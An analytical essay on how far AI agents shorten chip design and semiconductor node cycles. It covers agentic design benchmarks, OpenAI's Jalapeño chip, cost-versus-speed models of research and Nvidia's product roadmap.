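In 2026 several teams showed that AI agents could take a chip from a written description to a finished layout without human help. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), of the start-up Verkor, gave an agent a 219-word specification for a processor based on RISC-V, a free and open instruction set. In 12 hours it wrote the logic and the tests, fixed the errors it found, and produced several layouts that met their timing requirements at 1.48 gigahertz. *Design Conductor* compares the processor's test score with that of a low-power Intel Celeron from 2011.

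The result was impressive, but the processor was simple, and Tom's Hardware reports that the agent used tens of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Comparing this with an 18- to 36-month commercial project is unfair because a commercial chip is far larger and has to work in a customer's product. RISC-V designs are also freely available online, so the underlying models had probably seen some during training. The team acknowledges this criticism in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), along with the first system's weak handling of timing and its need for a very precise specification. The second version built an inference accelerator, a less familiar type of design, in 80 hours.

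*ChipOmni* (2026) went further towards a complete product. Its agent built a RISC-V processor, added memory, a timer and several connections for other devices, then took the whole system through layout and the final physical checks. The chip covers 5.42 square millimetres and contains 224,181 standard cells. Jalapeño is close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, 858 square millimetres, which is about 160 times the area of the ChipOmni chip.

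Systems like these work mainly by trial and error with ordinary design software. In *OpenLayout* (2026), a planning agent divides the job into tasks and a worker agent runs the commands in a commercial layout tool. An analyser picks the useful numbers out of the tool's long reports, a debugger looks for the cause of any failure, and an optimiser suggests improvements. The agents repeat this until the layout follows the fab's rules and signals arrive on time. They can work all night, but they must wait for the tools to run, so the speed of the design software will limit them more as the models get faster.

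AI agents still do poorly on harder tests of chip design. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 layout tasks and found that they understood the concepts much better than they could carry out the work with real tools. *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced another benchmark for turning logic code into a finished layout. In October Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released a benchmark on which the best agent, using Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6 percent, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents made the test deliberately hard, so the score does not mean that agents fail at five-sixths of a designer's ordinary work.

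All these scores are likely to rise quickly. Chip design suits AI agents because software can check most of the results and the agents can easily try again. Limited access to good examples may be a bigger obstacle. 虎嗅网 points out that most real designs stay inside chip companies, which have little reason to share them with a model developer that might become a competitor.

### Verification

Faster logic design saves little if verification takes as long as before. ChipAgents has published a breakdown of the time it expects its product to save in *Accelerating Design Verification with AI Agents*. Dividing each overall saving by the claimed cut for that step gives the share of design time that the company assumes the step takes:

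| Step | Assumed share of design time | Claimed cut | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 10% | 75% | 7.5% |
| Logic design | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Verification | 55% | 90% | 49.5% |
| Debugging | 15% | 80% | 12% |

The savings add up to 81 percent, but they are a seller's claims, not measurements from a finished project. The share of time each task takes is more useful. If verification takes 55 percent of the time, an agent that wrote perfect logic code instantly would directly save only 15 percent, plus any debugging it avoided. Without the claimed cut in verification, the total saving falls to 31.5 percent.

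According to Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*, thousands of engineers at Nvidia use billions of hours of computing a year to run millions of tests on their designs. The article announces an agent from Cadence, a major maker of design software, that will let each of those engineers run hundreds of simulations. *Generative and Agentic AI in Chip Design Explained*, from Cadence's competitor Synopsys, describes tools that generate logic code and the tests for it. Nvidia has built its own system, Marco, which splits a job into linked tasks and assigns them to agents that write code or analyse timing reports.

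A company can use faster verification to finish earlier, or to run ten times as many tests in the same period and lower the risk of a mistake in the finished chip. The second choice could save more time on average. Suppose one chip in three needs a second set of masks and each repeat takes six months. The average delay is then two months, so AI agents that halved the number of repeats would save an average of one month per chip, even if tape-out came no earlier.

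### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is the best test so far of whether AI shortens a commercial project. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had taken the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced custom chip. This usually takes 18 to 24 months, so Jalapeño's schedule would be 9 to 15 months shorter.

The project's length depends on where the count starts. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the team's first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out. By that measure, the saving is only two to eight months. The longer count includes recruiting and early decisions about what to build, which companies may leave out when they quote a typical design time, so a fair comparison probably lies between the longer and shorter counts.

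AI was only one reason for the speed. OpenAI credits its models, close work between its hardware and software engineers, and the experience of its partner Broadcom. Shilov adds that Broadcom could reuse logic it already had. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI began using GPT-4o for the design in early 2025. That model was far weaker than those of late 2026, so Broadcom's contribution probably explains more of the time saved than AI does. OpenAI's next chips should show more clearly what AI can do, since much better models are now available.

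OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will have taken longer to get from tape-out to first use than OpenAI says it took to design. Sixteen months from the middle of 2024 puts tape-out in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, nearly a year later, the company was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to start using it by the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027.

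AI did help with the software in this later period. A new chip needs kernels, small programs that carry out the main calculations efficiently, and engineers usually have to write new ones for each family of AI models. OpenAI says its engineers and models got three more AI models running well within two months. For some parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. Engineers can do much of this work while they wait for production chips, so it makes the chip more useful when it arrives but may not make it arrive sooner.

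### AI in process development and manufacturing

Process developers have demonstrated less benefit from AI so far. The most careful experiment comes from Lam Research, which makes the machines that etch patterns into wafers. In *Human–Machine Collaboration for Improving Semiconductor Process Development*, Kanarik and colleagues (2023) set up a game in which engineers and algorithms had to find machine settings that would etch a deep, narrow hole of the required shape at the lowest total cost. Players paid for each trial, which was run on a computer model of the wafer.

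The algorithms alone usually did worse than the best engineer, because they wasted money on hopeless settings at the beginning. They were much better than people at the fine adjustments near the end. When an experienced engineer started the work and an algorithm finished it, the cost was half what the engineer needed alone.

This matters more for the node cycle than many of the larger savings in chip design, because the algorithm reduced the number of trials. On a real process, fewer trials in sequence would mean less time waiting for wafers. But the gain was for a single etching step on a simulated wafer, and a full process has hundreds of steps that affect each other. The algorithms were also much simpler than today's AI models, which can draw on a good deal of chemistry and physics and might avoid the poor start.

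Chipmakers already use computational lithography on a large scale. Light bends as it passes the fine features of a mask, so the pattern on the wafer differs from the pattern on the mask. Engineers therefore calculate a distorted mask that will print the shape they want, which takes a lot of computing. In 2023 Nvidia announced cuLitho, software that runs the calculation on its graphics processors about 40 times faster. Nvidia said a mask that had taken two weeks could now be ready overnight. TSMC began moving the software into production in 2024.

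Most of that gain came from faster hardware and rewritten programs, not AI, although Nvidia later added an AI method that it said doubled the speed again. A chip needs dozens of masks, but a fab with enough computers can calculate many at once, so it saves closer to two weeks per chip than two weeks per mask. Process developers can benefit repeatedly because they order new masks for each round of test chips. But two weeks is still a small part of each round, since the wafers take 14 to 20 weeks.

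AI can also help with yield, for example by sorting images of defects or by searching thousands of measurements to find which machine caused them. Fabs have used software for this for many years. Outsiders can't easily judge how much newer AI adds, because chip makers closely guard their yield figures. An engineer who finds the cause of a defect in an hour instead of a week still has to run new wafers to check that the fix worked.

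### How much earlier would a chip ship?

Suppose a custom chip takes 18 months to design and another 12 months to get from tape-out to first use, roughly as Jalapeño did. Design is then 60 percent of the 30-month project. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and changes nothing else, the project gets shorter by:

saving = *s* × (1 − 1/*k*)

With *s* at 0.6 and *k* at 2, the saving is 30 percent, or nine months. This is Amdahl's law again, and it has the same kind of limit:

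| Design | Design time | Tape-out to first use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| AI halves the time | 9 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| AI cuts it by 81 percent, as ChipAgents claims | 3.4 months | 12 months | 15.4 months |
| AI designs it instantly | 0 months | 12 months | 12 months |

Nine months is a large gain for a company whose chips may be outdated in two or three years. The calculation leaves out other delays, such as waiting for space in a TSMC fab or for memory chips, and it assumes that the company ships as soon as it can. It also measures how long one chip takes, not how often a company releases one. Nvidia already releases new chips every year by working on several at once.

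Faster chip design does not shorten the node cycle, because companies design the first chips for a new node while the foundry is still developing the process. Take a foundry that starts volume production of a new node every 36 months, as TSMC now does. A customer that needs 18 months to design a chip has to start at least 18 months before production begins to be ready in time. If AI halves the design time, the customer can start nine months later, work from more settled information about the process and include newer ideas. But the chip arrives no earlier, because it cannot ship in volume until the process is ready.

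Shape of Code lists when foundries began mass production of nine nodes, from 90 nanometres at the end of 2004 to 5 nanometres in early 2020, or about one every 23 months. Some of these nodes were only small steps from the one before. TSMC's cycle has since lengthened to three years, over the same period that AI came into use in commercial chip design. Faster design did not prevent this slowdown, but nodes also became harder to develop, so the cycle might have lengthened even more without AI.

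Design plays a small part in developing a process. Engineers need layouts for test chips, and they try out standard cells on a proposed transistor before they commit to it. If this design work held up progress for 10 percent of a 36-month cycle, halving it would bring the next node forward by less than two months. Running fewer wafer experiments could save more time. If 24 of the 36 months went on six successive wafer runs of four months each, and AI helped engineers learn as much from four runs, the node would arrive eight months earlier.

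## Would cheaper research lower costs or shorten the cycle?

If research becomes cheaper, a chip maker can keep its schedule and spend less, or use the savings to release the next node sooner. People argued about this choice long before AI could do useful chip research. At first they argued about whether the pace of Moore's law depends on how fast engineers can think.

### Faster engineers and a faster Moore's law

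In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil had a chart showing the power of a $1,000 computer rising on a steady trend to match a human brain, then a thousand brains, and later a billion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), an AI risk researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls asking Kurzweil why the trend would stay the same once minds with that much computing power existed. Yudkowsky expected such minds to design chips faster than people do. Kurzweil replied that they were exactly what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that improving chips might get harder as fast as machines got better at solving problems, which would leave the schedule unchanged.

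Kurzweil was answering on the spot and, Yudkowsky says, may have changed his mind since. But Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. In his view, each generation of chips requires a certain amount of new knowledge, and how long it takes depends on how quickly engineers can acquire that knowledge. Faster engineers should therefore speed up Moore's law. Chips might become much harder to improve at some point, but it would be a strange coincidence if this happened just as AI started doing the research.

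Taken literally, the argument leads to the absurd result that computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Suppose the researchers are programs running on the chips they design, and computing speed doubles after every 18 months of research as they experience it. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on, with the total time approaching 36 months. Yudkowsky uses the calculation only to show which way the pace would change, not as a literal prediction.

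In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished researchers who run on chips from researchers who only use them. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had been given computers from 2018, the next doubling might have taken 17 months instead of 18, because computing power was not what held them back. One commenter objected that engineers need up-to-date computers to simulate new chips, and Yudkowsky accepted that this might be true of simulating the physics of new technologies. The economist Robin Hanson called the model of researchers running on chips "extremely stark" because it left out what even the simplest growth models include. Today's AI falls between Yudkowsky's two cases because AI agents run on chips but do only part of the engineers' work, while people and machines do the rest.

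Readers of *New report*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the 2013 paper, raised two further objections. The first was that better software and shared knowledge had been making engineers faster all along, so the historical rate already includes some acceleration. We should then expect the curve to bend upwards only if AI improves engineers' work faster than earlier tools did. The second was that chip makers still have to build fabs, and faster thinking does not make construction much faster. This second objection is enough to rule out infinitely many doublings in a finite time. If half of the original 18 months is physical work that never speeds up, and the rest halves with each doubling, successive doublings take 18, 13.5 and 11.25 months, and none ever takes less than nine.

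In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky also allowed for something like a coordination target. He suggested that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep to the rate the industry expected, while the real difficulty of the work rose and fell irregularly. The steady curve would then reflect Intel's spending decisions and be poor evidence of how fast its engineers could have gone. Yudkowsky thought this could be tested, since someone at Intel would have had to make those decisions, but he knew of no data that would settle it.

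By 2013 he also no longer thought that Moore's law would matter much to how fast AI improves itself. He expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms. He thought an AI that needed more computing power would spread to existing computers, because waiting for a factory to produce a new generation of chips would take too long. He may be right about AI, but chip makers still have to decide what to do with cheaper research.

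### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any company. A firm chooses the length of its node cycle, *T*, to make this cost as low as possible:

cost of a node = *B*/(*T* − *T*₀) + *dT*

*T*₀ is the irreducible time, which research labour cannot shorten however cheap it is. *B* is the research burden, which depends on how much work the node takes and how much that work costs. The model divides *B* by the time beyond *T*₀, so the research bill rises steeply as the firm gets closer to *T*₀. *d* is what each year of delay costs the firm, mostly in lost sales.

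A longer cycle makes research cheaper and delay more expensive. The total is lowest when a little more delay would cost exactly as much as it saved on research, which happens when *B*/(*T* − *T*₀)² = *d*. Solving for *T* gives:

best cycle = *T*₀ + √(*B*/*d*)

Suppose *T*₀ is 1.5 years, *B* is 1 and *d* is 4, with money in billions of dollars. The best cycle is then two years. Research costs $2 billion and delay costs $8 billion.

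Yudkowsky noted that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new generations twice as fast. One possible reason is that it would lose money. In the model, doubling the research budget to $4 billion would shorten the cycle only to 1.75 years, so the firm would spend another $2 billion to gain three months worth $1 billion. Yudkowsky's own explanation was that many discoveries have to come one after another, so extra researchers can't work on the later ones yet. Carl Shulman, who commented on his draft, added that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

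Now suppose AI makes research four times cheaper, so that *B* falls to 0.25. If the firm keeps its two-year cycle, its research bill drops to $0.5 billion and the pace does not change. If it chooses a new cycle, it goes down to 1.75 years and spends $1 billion. The table extends this to larger savings:

| Research becomes cheaper by | Research cost if the cycle stays at 2 years | Best new cycle | Research cost with the new cycle |
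|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $2 billion | 2 years | $2 billion |
| 4 times | $0.5 billion | 1.75 years | $1 billion |
| 16 times | $0.125 billion | 1.625 years | $0.5 billion |
| 100 times | $0.02 billion | 1.55 years | $0.2 billion |

A firm that can choose its cycle therefore takes some of the savings in money and some in time. Even free research could not bring the cycle below 1.5 years. The split depends on the shape of the cost curve, which nobody has measured for chip nodes. If the research bill rose with the square of 1/(*T* − *T*₀), for example, making research four times cheaper would shorten the cycle to about 1.8 years instead of 1.75.

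The firm has only a weak reason to shorten its cycle. If research becomes four times cheaper, the firm saves $1.5 billion by keeping its old schedule and $2 billion by moving to the best new one. The faster cycle adds only $0.5 billion in savings, so a fairly small obstacle, such as a supplier that is not ready, could be enough to keep the firm on its old schedule.

In these terms, Kurzweil was suggesting that the research burden might grow as fast as AI reduced it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that the research effort behind the doubling of chip density grew by about 7 percent a year. If the burden keeps growing at that rate, it will cancel a single fourfold saving in about 20 years. To shorten the cycle permanently, AI would have to keep reducing the burden faster than it grew.

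The best cycle length depends on the ratio between the burden and the cost of delay. If both grow 18-fold, the cycle stays the same length and research spending grows 18-fold. That resembles the industry's history from 1971 to 2014, so in this model a growing market could have kept the pace steady without a shared target.

### What a shared target changes

A shared target matters when a firm would prefer to go more slowly. Suppose the burden has risen to 2.25. A firm would now choose a cycle of 2.25 years and spend $3 billion on research if it ignored its rivals. But it expects them to release the next node after two years and fears losing customers if it is three months late, so it keeps to two years and spends $4.5 billion.

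AI then starts to make research cheaper. At first the firm has no reason to speed up, since it is already going faster than it would like. Its research has to become 2.25 times cheaper before two years is the cycle it would choose for itself. Until then, the whole benefit goes into the budget, which falls from $4.5 billion to $2 billion. Only further savings shorten the cycle:

| Research becomes cheaper by | Cycle | Research cost |
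|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 years | $4.5 billion |
| 1.5 times | 2 years | $3 billion |
| 2.25 times | 2 years | $2 billion |
| 4 times | 1.875 years | $1.5 billion |
| 9 times | 1.75 years | $1 billion |

AI's effect would appear in a company's research budget much earlier than in the dates of its new nodes, which might show no change for the first few years. But outsiders could still miss it, because the company might spend the savings on other projects, and chip makers' published accounts do not separate research on a new process from the design of new products.

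The order of events depends on whether firms have to hurry to meet the target. If they could already go faster than the target, as they could in the late 1990s, cheaper research might shorten the cycle at once. If research is quickly getting harder, AI may at first stop the cycle from getting longer. With a burden of 2.25 and no target, the cycle would be 2.25 years, and AI that made research 2.25 times cheaper would bring it back to two.

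### Suppliers who have to be ready together

So far the model has treated the industry as one firm, but a node depends on many suppliers and can't arrive until all of them are ready. Suppose the resist will be ready in 20 months, the measuring instruments in 22 and the lithography machine in 24. AI that halves the resist maker's development time doesn't make the node arrive any sooner. Saving four months on the lithography machine brings the node forward by only two, because the chip maker still has to wait for the instruments.

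Suppliers also have to decide whether to hurry before they know what the others will do. Take two suppliers that each earn $10 million if the node arrives on the old date and $15 million if it arrives early. Getting ready early costs each of them an extra $3 million in research. The node arrives early only if both are ready, so one supplier's profit, in millions of dollars, depends on both choices:

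| | The other supplier is early | The other supplier keeps the old date |
|---|---|---|
| This supplier is early | 12 | 7 |
| This supplier keeps the old date | 10 | 10 |

Each supplier should hurry if it expects the other to be early, and wait if it expects the other to keep the old date. If both plan to wait, neither can gain by hurrying alone, so the industry can get stuck at the slower pace even though both suppliers would earn more at the faster one. In this example, a supplier should hurry only if it thinks the other is at least 60 percent likely to hurry too.

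Cheaper research makes hurrying less risky for a supplier. If AI cuts the extra cost of hurrying from $3 million to $1 million, a 20 percent chance that the other suppliers will also be early is enough to justify it. This matters more when there are many suppliers, because each depends on all the others. With ten suppliers, if each of the other nine has an independent 90 percent chance of being early, the chance that all nine will be is only 39 percent. At those odds, hurrying is worth an extra $1 million but not $3 million.

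AI could therefore speed up the industry both by saving work and by making suppliers more willing to take a risk on a new date. But the savings have to reach every supplier. If AI helps nine suppliers but not the tenth, the tenth still needs a good reason to spend the full $3 million, and the node may be delayed until it does.

A roadmap can help with both problems, because it also shows which part of a node is likely to be late. According to Flamm, the US planners stepped up research on likely "showstoppers", the missing technologies that could hold up the whole schedule. Without a roadmap, companies might use AI where it saves them the most money, even if a different part is delaying the node.

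### The price of saving time

In the model, a firm can finish research sooner by paying more, but each month saved costs more than the last. This is a standard idea in the economics of research. One reason is that each additional staff member contributes less than the one before. Another is that a team that starts the next step before it has all the results of the previous one may have to redo some of its work. A firm can also try several approaches at once, but then it pays for the ones that fail.

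Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, studied projects in which a team can think of many possible approaches and each has a low chance of working. He showed that the team can shorten the expected time to completion by scheduling the attempts differently. A small example shows how this works and what it might cost. Suppose each attempt needs a four-month run of wafers and has a one in ten chance of success. The team runs a batch, waits for the results, and starts another batch if none of the attempts has worked:

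| Attempts in each batch | Expected time | Expected number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 months | 10 |
| 5 | 9.8 months | 12.2 |
| 10 | 6.1 months | 15.4 |
| 20 | 4.6 months | 22.8 |

The first reductions in time add little to the cost. Running five attempts at once instead of one cuts the expected time by three-quarters and costs only 22 percent more. Going from ten to 20 saves a month and a half and costs almost 50 percent more. The project takes at least four months, the time needed for one batch. Chip makers already run many experiments in parallel, so they have probably already made the reductions that add little cost.

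If AI halved the cost of each attempt, a team that had been running five at once could run 20 at once for slightly less money in total and finish in 4.6 months instead of 9.8. But much of the cost of an attempt is wafers and machine time, which cheaper research labour does not reduce. AI that made better guesses would help more. If it raised the chance of success from one in ten to one in five, a team running five attempts at once would need about 5.9 months and only 7.4 attempts, saving both time and money.

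The example assumes that the attempts are independent and that one success is enough. Developing a process is usually harder because later attempts depend on what engineers learn from earlier failures, and many separate problems have to be solved before the process works. Some of these problems can't be solved until others are, so the minimum time is much longer than a single batch takes.

### Testing the model on the chip industry

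If the irreducible time is 1.5 years and the research burden stays the same, shortening the cycle from three years to two years triples the research cost of each node. Nodes also arrive more often, so yearly spending rises by a factor of 4.5. The speed-up of the 1990s should therefore have been very expensive, unless something else changed.

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, report research spending from 1993 to 2004 for Intel and AMD, its main rival in processors. Both companies spent a fairly constant share of revenue on research, with no sudden jump, averaging 11 percent at Intel and 20 percent at AMD. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's suggestion that Intel adjusted its research as the difficulty varied, since the share should then have fluctuated more. But sales were growing quickly, so Intel could spend much more without the share rising.

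Later figures better fit the idea that Intel was spending more and more to stay on schedule. Yudkowsky put its research spending at about 17 percent of sales in 2013, well above the earlier average, although Intel was still introducing a node about every two years. However, the figure includes product design, and slower sales growth would also raise the share.

There may be another reason the speed-up did not cost Intel more. If Intel had been waiting for new equipment, part of its minimum time was the time its suppliers took to develop that equipment. The minimum would then have fallen when the suppliers sped up, and the cost of their research would not have appeared in Intel's accounts.

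Pillai (2013) argues for this explanation in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*. In the model, equipment makers produce improvements at random times. A processor maker skips most of them because adopting new equipment is expensive (Intel estimated the cost of its 32-nanometre process at $7 billion). It waits until it has fallen far enough behind the best available equipment to justify the cost, then catches up in one step.

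Intel's average wait between nodes fell from 4.35 years in 1971–1989 to about two years in 1990–2000, and stayed there until 2008. Pillai treats the shrinkage per step as roughly constant, though transistors shrank by about 40 percent per step in the first period and about 30 percent afterwards. Pillai's best estimate is that Intel adopted every fourth improvement throughout, while the suppliers went from producing 0.92 improvements a year to 1.96. At those rates, four improvements took 4.35 years in the first period and about two years afterwards. Pillai takes the three-year forecasts in the roadmaps of the 1990s as a sign that the faster supply surprised the industry.

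In this model, if AI made it cheaper for Intel to adopt new equipment but did nothing for the equipment makers, Intel might adopt more often but in smaller steps, and transistors would shrink at the same average rate as before. Only faster progress among the suppliers would change that rate. Even then, Intel might wait for more improvements and take larger steps, so the time between nodes could fall by less than the suppliers' speed-up would imply.

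Pillai probably gives the suppliers too much credit, though. No complete record of equipment releases was available, so Pillai inferred the suppliers' pace from when Intel adopted new nodes. Intel was two or three years behind the DRAM makers around 1990 and then caught up, so some of the suppliers' apparent speedup must have been Intel adopting equipment that others already used. Pillai also treats the suppliers' pace as given, so the model can't show whether a large customer willing to pay more could have made them go faster.

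### Does competition turn savings into speed?

Competition should make delay more expensive, because a late firm loses customers to its rivals. In the simple model, doubling the cost of delay from 4 to 8 shortens the cycle from two years to about 1.85 and raises the research bill from $2 billion to $2.8 billion. Miltersen and Schwartz reach a similar result in a more detailed model of firms that compete in research. In their model, competition generally speeds up product development and makes success more likely, but the firms spend more in total and their projects are worth less to them.

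Goettler and Gordon found the opposite for processors. They estimated how much buyers valued better chips and lower prices, and how effectively Intel and AMD turned research into performance. They then calculated that without AMD, Intel would have improved its chips 4.2 percent faster and charged about 50 percent more, and consumers would have been $12 billion a year worse off.

This is because processors do not wear out. In 2004, 82 percent of people buying a PC were replacing an old one, so Intel was competing with the chips it had already sold as well as with AMD. It had to offer something better to get people to upgrade, and without AMD it could charge more when they did. Competition would lead to faster progress than monopoly if many more people were buying their first computer, or if buyers cared a lot about quality and little about price.

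The effect is small. If the 4.2 percent applied to the node cycle, it would shorten a 24-month cycle to 23 months. But Goettler and Gordon measured performance, which also depends on design, so their result may not apply to new nodes. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a company without close rivals would simply keep the savings from AI. TSMC has few rivals at the leading edge, but it too has to give its customers a reason to replace the chips they already have.

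### Rivals that go early

A company that expects its rivals to keep the old schedule may still do better by going early. In the model, a firm whose research has become four times cheaper gains $0.5 billion by shortening its cycle from two years to 1.75, even if it takes no customers from its rivals, and more if it does. Its rivals would then have to follow or lose business, and the savings they had all hoped to keep would be spent on shortening the cycle.

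Probably the most serious objection to the idea that cheaper research would mainly lower costs is that a shared target gives firms a strong reason not to be late, but much less reason not to be early. When the roadmap called for a slower pace after 1999, chip makers went faster anyway. The old two-year target also matters much less now, since TSMC takes about three years between full nodes. TSMC may still have to spend more than it would like to meet the dates it announces for its own nodes, because its customers plan products around those dates.

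However, a firm can go early only if its suppliers are ready. That was easier for Intel when it could buy from several lithography companies than it is for any chip maker that now depends on ASML. If the date depends on ASML's next machine, chip makers gain nothing from finishing first, even if they all have cheaper research. They might then compete by getting better yields or denser layouts from the same machine.

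### Savings that pay for more chips

If research gets cheaper, companies may also do more of it. Suppose AI cut the cost of a chip design from $270 million to a quarter of that, about $68 million. A company that expected to sell a million chips would then need to recover about $68 on each one instead of $270. Products that had been too specialised for an advanced node might become worth making, and the industry could end up spending as much on design as before but producing more kinds of chips.

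These extra chips could bring the next node forward indirectly, because more customers would want it and each year of delay would cost the foundry more. If research became four times cheaper and the cost of delay also rose fourfold, the model's best cycle would fall from two years to 1.625, and research spending would return to its original $2 billion. An observer might see more products and a somewhat faster schedule, but no savings.

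The effect would be weaker if the foundry lacked the capacity to make the extra chips. It might then build more fabs for its existing nodes before spending more on the next one. Cheaper design could even reduce demand for a new node, if engineers used AI to design better chips for an old process.

### Shortening the irreducible time

The model treats the irreducible time as fixed, but AI might shorten that too. Any reduction would shorten the best cycle by the same amount. If *T*₀ fell from 1.5 years to 1.2, the best cycle would fall from two years to 1.7, and research would still cost $2 billion. To reach the same cycle through cheaper research alone, AI would have to make research more than six times cheaper.

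Simulation is the most obvious way to shorten the cycle. If engineers could trust a computer model of a process step, they could try thousands of settings without making a wafer. They would still have to check the simulation against real wafers, most often for new materials and transistor shapes, where they have the least data. Robots and better control software could also cut the time wafers spend waiting between machines.

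Yudkowsky considers the general problem that fast-thinking researchers might spend most of their time waiting for slow instruments, as astronomers already wait for telescopes. He argues that companies have had little reason to build faster instruments while human thought was the slower part of the work. Once thinking was fast and cheap, they would invest in speeding up whatever delayed the research. He also admits that new instruments take much longer to build than new software, so the delay could last for some time.

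Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night, which he takes as evidence that thinking is usually the bottleneck in research. If equipment were the limit, as it is in particle physics, nobody would leave it idle. Several readers replied that their laboratories ran all night, with researchers taking turns to watch the equipment. Fabs also run day and night, because their machines are too expensive to leave unused. By Yudkowsky's test, then, developing a new process is more like particle physics than like most research, and chip makers have for decades had good reason to speed up their machines. AI may find improvements that they missed, but it would be working on a problem that others have already worked on.

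## Do the schedules of AI chip makers and data-centre builders work like the old roadmap?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, regularly shows a slide that lists the company's coming AI chips by name and year. This slide is the closest thing the AI industry has to the old semiconductor roadmap. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the research group Epoch AI, so memory makers, server builders and data-centre owners have good reason to plan around Nvidia's dates.

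### What Nvidia announced and what it delivered

In *GTC 2025* (2025), a report on its own conference, Nvidia promised an "annual rhythm" of new hardware, including graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. According to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026), Nvidia showed its plans to 2027 in June 2024 and added 2028 in March 2025. In March 2026 it gave more detail about the years to 2028 but did not add another, so the published schedule now extends two years ahead instead of three.

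Nvidia releases new AI chips every year, but a new design only about every two years. It launched Hopper in late 2022, began selling Blackwell in late 2024 and Rubin in 2026, and plans Feynman for 2028. In the years between, it releases an "Ultra" version of the existing design. Blackwell Ultra does 50 percent more low-precision calculations a second than the original Blackwell and has about 54 percent more memory, but reads that memory no faster, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

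Two years is still faster than the roughly three that TSMC now takes for a full node. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the March 2026 keynote, Huang says that "Moore's Law has run out of steam" and that further speed has to come from designing hardware and software for particular uses. Nvidia also puts more silicon into each product. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* notes that one Blackwell GPU contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon). Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell Ultra GPU costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and performs about 200 times as well, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance for the money.

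Nvidia has so far kept to the dates it gave in March 2025, which ITdaily's *Blackwell Ultra, Vera Rubin and Feynman* and GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap* reported at the time:

| Product | Announced date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | On sale by mid-2025 |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | Shipping |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Date unchanged in March 2026 |
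| Feynman | 2028 | Date unchanged in March 2026 |

Rubin's arrival date is less clear than the table suggests. *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* (Peddie, 2026) described it as "now shipping" in March, but Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. The March shipments were probably samples. Nvidia published its first measurements from working chips in August and results from an industry benchmark in November (Nvidia, 2026). A product promised for "the second half" also counts as on time if it arrives at any point in those six months.

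Nvidia has kept to the main specification it promised for a full rack of Rubin chips, which was 3.6 exaflops, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second, using 4-bit numbers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 50 petaflops (a twentieth of an exaflop) for each GPU, and 72 of them make exactly 3.6 exaflops. In 2025 Huang decided to count dies instead of GPUs and called the rack NVL144. Nvidia now sells it as NVL72, but the lower number doesn't mean the system is smaller.

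Blackwell had a worse start. Nvidia told investors in August 2024 that it had changed one of the chip's masks to improve yield. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell sales were $7.7 billion that year, all in the last quarter, and about $130 billion in 2025.

AI tools for chip design improved greatly between March 2025 and late 2026, yet Nvidia did not bring any of these dates forward. Its engineers may have used the time saved to improve the chips, or may have been waiting for memory and packaging.

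### How suppliers plan around one company

Tom's Hardware describes the 2025 announcements as a way to help Nvidia's partners plan for the next transitions. Nvidia said then that the Rubin rack would fit the infrastructure built for Blackwell, so a data-centre owner could install Blackwell and replace it later without rebuilding the hall. Rubin Ultra needs more preparation. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* reports that it uses a new rack, Kyber, with vertical trays and liquid cooling as standard. Nvidia has said a full rack will draw about 600 kilowatts. A builder who wants to use the rack in 2027 has to order the power equipment and cooling before the chip exists.

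Memory makers face a similar problem. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of DRAM chips placed right beside the processor. Rubin Ultra needs a new version, HBM4e. TSMC has to supply both the processor dies and much of the advanced packaging that joins them to the memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor dies, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. Extra dies would therefore have sat unused, like the resist that was ready three years before its lithography machine.

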